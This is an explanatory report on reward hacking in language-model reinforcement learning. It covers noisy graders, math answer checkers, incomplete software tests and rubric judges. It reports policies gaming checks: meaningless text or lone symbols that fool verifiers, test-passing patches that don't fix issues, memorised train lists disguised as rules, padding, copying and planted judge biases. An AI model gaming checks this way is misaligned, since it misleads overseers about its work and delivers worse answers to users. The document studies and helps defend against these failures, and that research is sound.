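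A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain decisions by citing the relevant features. The true reward is an F1 score, using the same formula as ProcessBench, minus penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision. The score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, which is how much of a minimal set of features sufficient to settle the decision the policy cites. If three features settle a decision and the policy cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, recall is 1 but precision is 3/8, so the score is 0.55 before penalties.

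Before training, the researchers measured each grader's selection error, which is the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. A tie counts as half an error. Suppose three explanations have true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a grader scores them 1, 1 and 0. It ties one pair and ranks the other two pairs correctly, so its selection error is 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17. A grader that gives every explanation the same score has a selection error of 0.5.

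The policy's true reward was 0.731 before training. The last column shows its true reward after 150 steps, as a range where there were two runs.

| Grader | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838–0.905 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.639–0.667 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
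| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.648–0.678 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.806–0.844 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.840–0.875 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The figure for the judge's selection error comes from a separate test on the training rules. The range for outdated rules covers eight versions of the rules, each missing a different one.

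The grader that checked for sufficiency was too lenient because citing extra features never lowered the score it gave. In one run, the average number of features the policy cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. On 96 new cases, this grader gave the trained policy a score of 0.940, while the policy's true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

The outcome-only grader had the largest selection error but did less damage. Almost every rollout stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually received the same reward, and the policy got no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps.

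Misreading 15% of features did far more harm than reversing 15% of groups did in Plesner and colleagues' work. With ten features, the grader misreads at least one in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The result also depended on the optimiser. In an earlier setup without a limit on gradient size, the true reward fell to 0.083 at the same error rate.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the damage, relative to training with the exact grader, in one formula:

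loss of true reward ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

For this formula, they remeasured selection error on the training rules. In the original experiments, β was 1.81 for graders that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for graders that scored them too low. The lenient graders therefore did 2.3 times as much damage as the strict ones per unit of selection error that reached the policy. They fitted the formula after seeing these results, and it predicted only about half the damage from the outcome-only grader.

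### What replicated

The researchers repeated the experiments with new training software, two model families and several technical settings. Training with the sufficiency grader produced a lower true reward than training with exact grading in all ten new runs, and the difference was more than two standard errors in seven. The sufficiency grader again overstated the policy's quality. The policy exploited the recall-only grader in the new setup too, and lenient graders again did more damage per unit of selection error than strict ones.

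The size of the damage did not replicate. The damage from the sufficiency grader was 0.218 in the original experiments but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones, and β fell to 0.565 for lenient graders and 0.175 for strict ones. Differences in the number of trainable weights and in numerical precision didn't explain the change. In the new runs, more supervised training beforehand raised a Phi policy's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764 and made it better at exploiting the same grader, which increased the damage from 0.017 to 0.087.

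In a harder test on fourteen real access policies, the model trained with the sufficiency grader still cited almost everything, but it got the highest F1 score of any version tested because gains in recall outweighed the loss of precision. Even an exactly computed reward can hide a bad habit such as over-citing if its formula favours that habit.

### What to measure before training

A developer can estimate p and x by checking a sample of the policy's own outputs against trusted labels. If p + x is close to 1, more training is unlikely to help. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both again at the end of training, because the error rates can change as the policy learns. They also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Between those figures, accuracy is a poor guide to whether training will help.

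Selection error adds information about ranking, which is closer to what GRPO uses. Whether the grader is lenient or strict on average suggests how much damage its ranking errors might do. A short trial run shows how often all rollouts in a group earn the same reward. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, these measurements together separated harmful graders from harmless ones better than the size of the graders' scoring errors did.

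An average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed across prompts. Suppose a grader is always right on 90% of prompts and always wrong on the other 10%. Its average J is 0.8, but J is −1 on the second group. GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt, so the policy learns wrong answers to those prompts however high the average is.

Selection error has a similar weakness because it depends on which examples are in the test. The sufficiency grader would have looked much safer if the researchers had not included explanations with too many features. Searching the policy's early outputs for features that earn undeserved reward can reveal common triggers, such as "python", but not exploits that the policy develops only later in training.

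## How do answer checkers and software tests fail as models improve?

Mathematics problems often come with a reference answer, and programming tasks with a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude from a survey of 58 studies that answer checkers tend to err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while software tests tend to err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Both problems can get worse as models improve, because stronger models solve problems that have more complicated answers and find more of the gaps in a set of tests.

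### How a checker compares two answers

A rule-based mathematics checker extracts the final answer from the text, usually from inside a box. It normalises the answer, for example by removing spaces and formatting commands, and compares it with the reference answer. The simplest checkers compare the characters. Others convert both answers into numbers or algebraic expressions, so 1/2 matches 0.5.

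Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give two examples of correct answers that a checker rejected. In one, the reference answer was π/4 and the model wrote 45°, which is the same angle. A checker that drops the degree sign would compare 45 with 0.785. In the other, the problem asked how many times the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference answer was C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four of the n corners, and the model wrote this out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

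Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used GPT-4o's labels as the ground truth, and these closely matched the labels of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. At least 98% of the answers that each checker accepted were correct. The table shows recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepted.

| Checker | Four mathematics datasets | Hardest of the four | General science |
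|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (compares text) | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 93% | 88% | 47% |

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested which forms of answer checkers wrongly reject by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Every rejection is therefore an error, so the audit doesn't need a separate judge to decide which answers are correct. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were different settings of the same library, Math-Verify, and disagreed on half of the rewrites. A model's measured accuracy can therefore depend on a checker setting that papers rarely report.

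Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration. Xin concludes that the main problem is careless text handling, which is easy to fix, rather than difficult mathematical notation. But about half of the rewrites in that test changed only spaces or punctuation. The checker rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of the rewrites involving sets, so set notation caused errors about as often but came up less. Real models also don't produce these kinds of rewrites in the same proportions as the test.

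One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which is 1 when the reference answer is 10,000. So it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when it was 10,000 or more. An average error rate of 16% for off-by-one answers would hide this pattern.

### Why rejected answers matter more for stronger policies

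Math-Verify accepted an average of 92% of the correct answers from two models that reason at length, and a higher share of those from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to problems that only stronger models can solve, which have answers that are harder to match by rule.

Recall doesn't have to fall for the problem to grow. If a policy is correct with probability q and the checker rejects a fraction p of correct answers but no wrong ones are accepted, then

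share of rejected answers that are correct = pq ÷ (pq + 1 − q)

If a checker rejects every wrong answer and 14% of correct ones, the share of rejected answers that are correct rises from 6% for a policy that is right 30% of the time to 56% for one that is right 90% of the time. Most of the answers that the second policy learns to avoid are therefore correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of real training data in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

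When the problem is only formatting, a policy can learn to write its answers in a form that the checker accepts, which limits the damage. This is harder when the answer itself is complicated. Similarly, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most in training when the answers are hard to check by rule.

### More accurate verifiers that policies could fool

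A model-based verifier can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier in which a language model rechecks only the answers that rule-based checks reject. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, using different models for the recheck. The table shows the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks after training on each of two mathematics datasets, and its best score on the science test GPQA after training on general science.

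| Second check | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| 1.5B reasoning model, not fine-tuned | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| General-verifier, 1.5B, fine-tuned by another team | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning made the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier more accurate on a fixed test. Among answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But when it was used to train a policy on DeepscaleR, the rewards it gave rose suddenly after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text. The verifier had been fine-tuned on genuine attempts at mathematics problems, so it had probably learned little about answers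 like these.

Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of misleading opening phrases from 21.7% to 35.0%, and that of empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%. It lowered the success rate of meaningless text from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet the policy still learned to exploit meaningless text. A low success rate in such a test doesn't guarantee that a policy won't exploit the verifier, because the policy needs only one kind of answer that works reliably.

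The untrained model was also easy to fool in these tests, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaws. If so, a stronger policy might find them. Fine-tuning does not always lead to hacking either, since the fine-tuned general-verifier improved on the rules with all three datasets. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but specialisation could outweigh the benefit of size. Deceptive answers succeeded 12.0% of the time against a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model and 1.2% of the time against the general model of the same size.

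The most robust verifiers were two xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning. In a training run with the 3-billion-parameter version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's labels. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more chances to influence the verdict. By contrast, in the Meta and Yale result, policies exploited every answer-only judge. But a verifier with an answer key only has to compare two short expressions, so it may gain less from reasoning than a judge of open-ended writing does.

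### Accuracy across disciplines

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers on about 4,000 university-level and competition questions. A reasoning model answered the questions, and human experts labelled each answer. The table shows how often the verifiers agreed with the experts when given the full response and room to reason.

| Verifier | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Overall |
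|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 9B | 82.8% | 96.2% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 90.9% |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | 68.8% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 94.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 70.8% | 88.0% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 85.4% | 92.6% | 84.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 74.7% | 83.8% | 83.4% | 95.9% | 84.7% |

Mathematics was the hardest subject for every verifier except the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which did slightly worse in biology. The xVerify models accepted only 54–65% of correct answers in mathematics. Larger models weren't always better, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did worse than the 14-billion-parameter one in every subject. The benchmark doesn't involve any training, so its scores may not predict how well a verifier works in training. General-verifier scored low, but Huang and colleagues had trained good policies using it as a second check after rule-based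 checking.

### Programs that pass incomplete tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a program should identify leap years, and its tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts every year divisible by four passes all three tests but wrongly accepts 1900. A program that only stores the three expected answers also passes. Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a popular set of small programming tasks, lowered models' success rates by up to 19–29%.

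The same happens with larger software. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a reported issue in a real project, and the project's tests determine whether its change, or patch, succeeds. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that passed the tests for 49 of these tasks without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on further inputs.

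| Attacking model | Tasks where a passing patch behaved differently from the reference | Tasks where it differed on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown any of the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier figure of 28.5% for the first row. Rajan has since corrected it, because three of the 14 tasks counted as exploitable passed only with the true fix. Similarly, in the last row, when Sonnet 5.5 had seen none of the reference fix, 31% of its passing patches were that fix, even though it had been told not to solve the issue.

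The tests were the same in every row, so the error rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A test suite that is adequate for one generation of models may not be for the next, which is one reason to doubt that any fixed coding reward will stay reliable.

These rates measure what the tests permit, which is more than models usually exploit. Rajan also checked patches that developers had put into training data because they passed the tests. Reviewing models judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes in one dataset, 5.4% in a second and 2.3% in a third, but no person checked these verdicts. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), new tests overturned 26.8% of the SWE-bench Verified patches that had passed every original test. That paper counts a patch as wrong if a new test can distinguish it from the reference fix, and many such differences may be harmless. In Rajan's first dataset, 19.4% of patches differed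 from the reference on a case that the issue describes, but the reviewing models considered more than half of those differences harmless.

Adding tests can create the opposite error, rejecting correct fixes. A language model wrote tests to block Rajan's exploits, but 61.9% of them failed on the correct fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its developers then had to correct 53 of the new suites because they required details specific to the reference fix. Careful human repair also leaves gaps. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, and Rajan's attacker still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

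### Learning to satisfy the check

A gap in the tests doesn't necessarily harm training. The leaky tests that Zhang studied barely affected accuracy on new problems, and Gupta and Joshi report that the undeserved reward didn't grow over 800 steps.

A gap in a checker is more dangerous when the same shortcut works on every task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and has to find the rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "trains with a red car go east." The checker only tests whether the answer gives every train the right direction, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes.

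To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked each answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which developers had trained with verifiable rewards, often submitted such lists, sometimes disguised as rules. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the paper classes as not trained this way, never did. GPT-5-mini used the shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. In total, the models used 40 shortcuts on the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 on the harder half.

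These models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so a controlled experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward increasingly exceeded what the answers would have earned after renaming, but the two stayed almost equal when renaming was built into the checker. The remedy was a check that tested for a general rule, and it did not require a larger grader. This check is specific to these puzzles, so other tasks would need their own.

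### Formal proofs

A formal specification can catch errors that tests miss, because it describes what a program must do for every input. In *SWE-Proof*, almost every patch that passed the original tests and a formal check also passed the new tests. The pass rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 17.8 points when the specification was structured but not formal.

Mathematicians can write an entire proof in a language such as Lean. Lean's kernel, its small core program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A policy can then earn a reward of 1 for a proof that passes and 0 for one that fails, without an answer key or a judge of its reasoning.

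A formal proof check can cover far more than people can read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof takes about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, yet the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the code a day after its release.

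They confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem, that the proof doesn't depend on a bug in the kernel, and that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Software could check most of this, but people had to judge the last point. 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the statement came directly from Mathlib, where Lean experts and number theorists had reviewed it repeatedly. Alpöge had announced a proof of a more general hypothesis, but the communities certified only the proof of the standard one.

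Small differences in a formal statement can change its meaning. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The formula a − b + b = a is true in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean it is false when a is 2 and b is 3. A statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. One benchmark problem defined N as the smallest period of a sequence but also counted zero as a period. No N could meet the conditions, so the theorem was trivial to prove.

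*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) searched five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems, for such defects. Automated checks raised 4,833 warnings, many of them possible false alarms or repeats across variants. The software proved that 398 of these warnings identified real defects, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. In training, a false statement wastes every rollout on it, and a policy can earn reward on a problem with contradictory assumptions by finding the contradiction.

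The software around the kernel can fail too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let some proofs appear successful without the usual kernel check. At least three proofs attributed to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and a newer tool called comparator restricts which assumptions and shortcuts a proof may use.

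Translation is a more persistent difficulty when problems are written in ordinary language. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that takes the policy's most common answer, translates the claim that this answer is correct into Lean, and tries to prove that claim. For three models, this gave about the same benchmark results as training with the true answers (35.40 against 35.56 in one case). But only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Since Lean's kernel checks proofs exactly, most errors probably came from the translation.

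## Does a stronger rubric grader stop reward hacking?

When a task has no answer key or tests, developers often use a rubric to reward the policy. In experiments on medical and scientific questions, a stronger grader greatly reduced reward hacking but didn't stop it. Some of the remaining reward hacking occurred because the rubrics left out qualities that a good answer needs.

### From criteria to a reward

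A rubric's positive weights mark things that a good answer does, and its negative weights mark faults. The grader's decisions on the criteria combine into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weights of the good criteria met + sizes of the negative weights avoided) ÷ (sum of the sizes of all weights)

Suppose someone writes that they have had chest pain for an hour and asks what to do. The table shows how two possible answers score on a made-up rubric whose weights add up to 12.

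| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer B, with one grading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Names at least two other warning signs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains why the person shouldn't drive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends a home remedy | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

Answer B names only one warning sign. If the grader credits it anyway, B beats A, and training makes answers like B more likely.

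### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often a policy benefits from such errors. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, or the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the other training settings the same. The reference judge, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

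Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. A criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploited, which keeps the estimate low.

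| Prompts | Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The exploitation rate can rise because real improvement is running out, even if the policy isn't exploiting the grader more often. Suppose the grader wrongly credits 20 new criteria at every check. If it also correctly credits 30 at an early check and only 10 at a later one, the rate rises from 40% to 67%.

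Other measurements show that the answers did get worse. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's reward kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers, so this result doesn't depend on the panel.

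More capable policies exploited the weak grader about as much as the original policy did. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger policies scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Errors by the panel may account for some of the exploitation measured under the strong grader. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Its F1 scores, averaged over the pass and fail labels, were 80.2 and 80.1, while the panel members' scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

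### How graders misapply criteria

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. Language models sorted these cases into three groups of similar size.

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. Answer B, with its single warning sign, is an example.
- In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer had left unsaid, for instance by treating a recommendation as if it came with the required reason.
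- In 29%, the match was too loose. The answer mentioned a related idea, or only the general topic, instead of the specific claim.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have gained more from weaknesses the graders had from the start than from new exploits. Splitting compound criteria could reduce the most common error without a better grader, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

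### A warning sign without a judge

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable those answers were for the same policy with and without the rubric:

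gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

A token that has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.3 without it contributes log 0.3 − log 0.5 = −0.51. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

This works because the policy was already good at following rubrics before training. The panel gave the untrained policy's answers an average reward of 0.75 when the policy saw the medical rubrics and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak grader never raised the score without rubrics in the prompt above 0.38.

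Within each run, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak grader, the gap stopped closing around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training grader's scores did not indicate that training should stop. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the stopping point by the gap lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing it by the training grader's score. The advantage of using the gap was therefore small in these runs.

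The gap measures only how closely the policy's answers resemble answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself. Under the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### What the rubric leaves out

For that comparison, the panel of three models judged the original policy's answers to medical prompts against those of the policy trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

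| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Criteria that rewarded a fact, a disclaimer or a style carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first type and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As answers satisfied more criteria of the first type, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false didn't rise. The policy may have made more mistakes simply because it made more claims.

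In the chest-pain example, even a perfect grader would still give Answer A 0.75 if the answer also recommended a dangerous dose of aspirin, because no criterion covers doses. A better grader can apply the criteria more accurately, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

A better grader can still limit the damage from an incomplete rubric. When answers were rated without the rubric, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after medical training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. For science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. A lenient grader gives credit for vague mentions, so padding earns the policy more reward. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak grader and 2.8 times under the strong one.

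The instructions for the judges without the rubric may have exaggerated the reversal. These judges were to pay special attention to factual correctness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The trained policy's answers differed from the original policy's in much the same way. The study shows that the verdict depends on the judges' instructions. It doesn't show which answers patients or scientists would prefer, because people didn't compare the two sets.

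The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where judges without a rubric rated the trained policy only 0.24 points lower overall. The HealthBench rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content, but the smaller disagreement isn't evidence that a more balanced rubric would have produced a better policy. The policy never trained on those rubrics, and its answers also lengthened less on these prompts.

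Removing the rubric doesn't make a judge reliable either. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports an experiment in which Meta researchers replaced sections of published computer science papers with versions written by a language model. Judges without a rubric preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, and a judge with a standard rubric scored it higher every time. The researchers propose aligning the rubrics with expert writing, and they report substantial gains for a model trained that way. The human evidence is 38 judgements, 18 of them made by the researchers on sections of their own papers.

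### Rewards for copying

A similar gap appears in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents before answering. Developers often check an answer's faithfulness, meaning whether the documents support what it says. An answer copied word for word from a document is perfectly faithful, even if it doesn't address the question.

In November 2026, *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* tested what happens when training rewards this kind of quality. The rewards came from easily computed measures of word overlap that stood in for the judges' criteria, not from the judges' own scores. Many policies learned to copy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the trained policies averaged 21% accuracy, compared with 51% for the original models, counting only answers that the policy stated itself. Across twelve retrained policies, more copying went with lower accuracy (a correlation of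 −0.74), although a judge that checks only faithfulness would have rated the copied text highly.

Penalizing bad formatting, a common fix, made the copying worse. The copy rate reached 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 in runs that used only a cleaning step. Some gaming was less harmful. Policies that repeated the question in a marked part of the answer stayed as accurate as before, and policies that answered first and copied afterwards mostly produced clutter.

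The judge's average score can also hide the problem. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used measure, returned no score for 28–41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the original models' answers to the same questions, so the average left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) changes what earns credit instead of improving the checker. Its reward counts a sentence only if the policy wrote it, it adds something to the question, and the documents support it. KL penalties and penalties for copying had only moved the policies to other shortcuts. Two language models compared the answers and rated the new method above all the earlier ones, but about the same as the untrained model.

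Checking whether each claim is supported leaves room for another shortcut, because a claim can be true but irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a reward that rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. The formula included a relevance term, but it was too weak to matter.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's many preferences the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a known preference themselves. In their testbed, CHERRL, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge marks each answer against a rubric, and a second copy adds a bonus if the answer has a chosen trait:

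training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the trait is present, otherwise 0)

The reference is the rubric score without the bonus. This score also comes from a language model, so it is clean only in that it lacks the planted preference.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, and on each they tested four traits that earned a bonus: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of dataset and trait. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the set format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy almost never produced them and so could not learn that they earned a bonus.

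The six policies discovered the bonus at very different times. To explain this, Wang and colleagues compared how common each trait was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. If a trait appears in 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones, its odds ratio is (0.2/0.8) ÷ (0.3/0.7) = 0.58. A ratio of 1 means the trait is unrelated to success.

| Trait that earns the bonus | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
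|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Set format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Traits that went with worse answers took longer to spread, presumably because worse answers earned lower rubric scores. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the order is consistent within each dataset. Once hacking began, the set format also spread more slowly than the other traits. When asked directly, the policy could produce that format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others.

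Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A developer who tested the judge with a 400-step run would have missed the problem, as would one who relied on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly above its 10.3 before training.

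Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the step at which hacking began by comparing early and late outputs in the training logs, without access to the clean score. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed hacking in three of the six runs. Each run had only one planted bias, while real judges have many.

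### Graders trained to apply rubrics

Developers can also train the grader to apply rubrics more reliably. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this at Huawei for questions about images. They first gave the grader less to judge. If a criterion has an exact answer, such as the time on a clock, the grader only copies the answer stated in the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. They hide the correct answer from the grader, because it might otherwise report that answer even if the response never mentioned it. The grader judges only the criteria that a program can't check.

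They also changed the scoring so that failing one essential criterion, or only partly meeting two, reduces the whole reward to zero. In an ordinary weighted sum, a response can make up for a serious failure by meeting enough minor criteria.

The grader was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 18,000 examples, whose labels combined the verdicts of several frontier models. Its accuracy on single criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, measured against labels of the same kind. It marked every criterion correctly for 87.3% of responses, up from 51.9%. Most of the improvement came from learning to follow the required format and procedure, and ordinary supervised training on the same data reached 94.3%.

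These rubrics had only about three criteria each, while the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed averaged 26. If errors were independent, a grader that is 95% accurate on each criterion would mark all 26 correctly for only about a quarter of answers (0.95²⁶ = 0.26). Each error would usually change the reward less than in a shorter rubric, but a policy would have more criteria to exploit.

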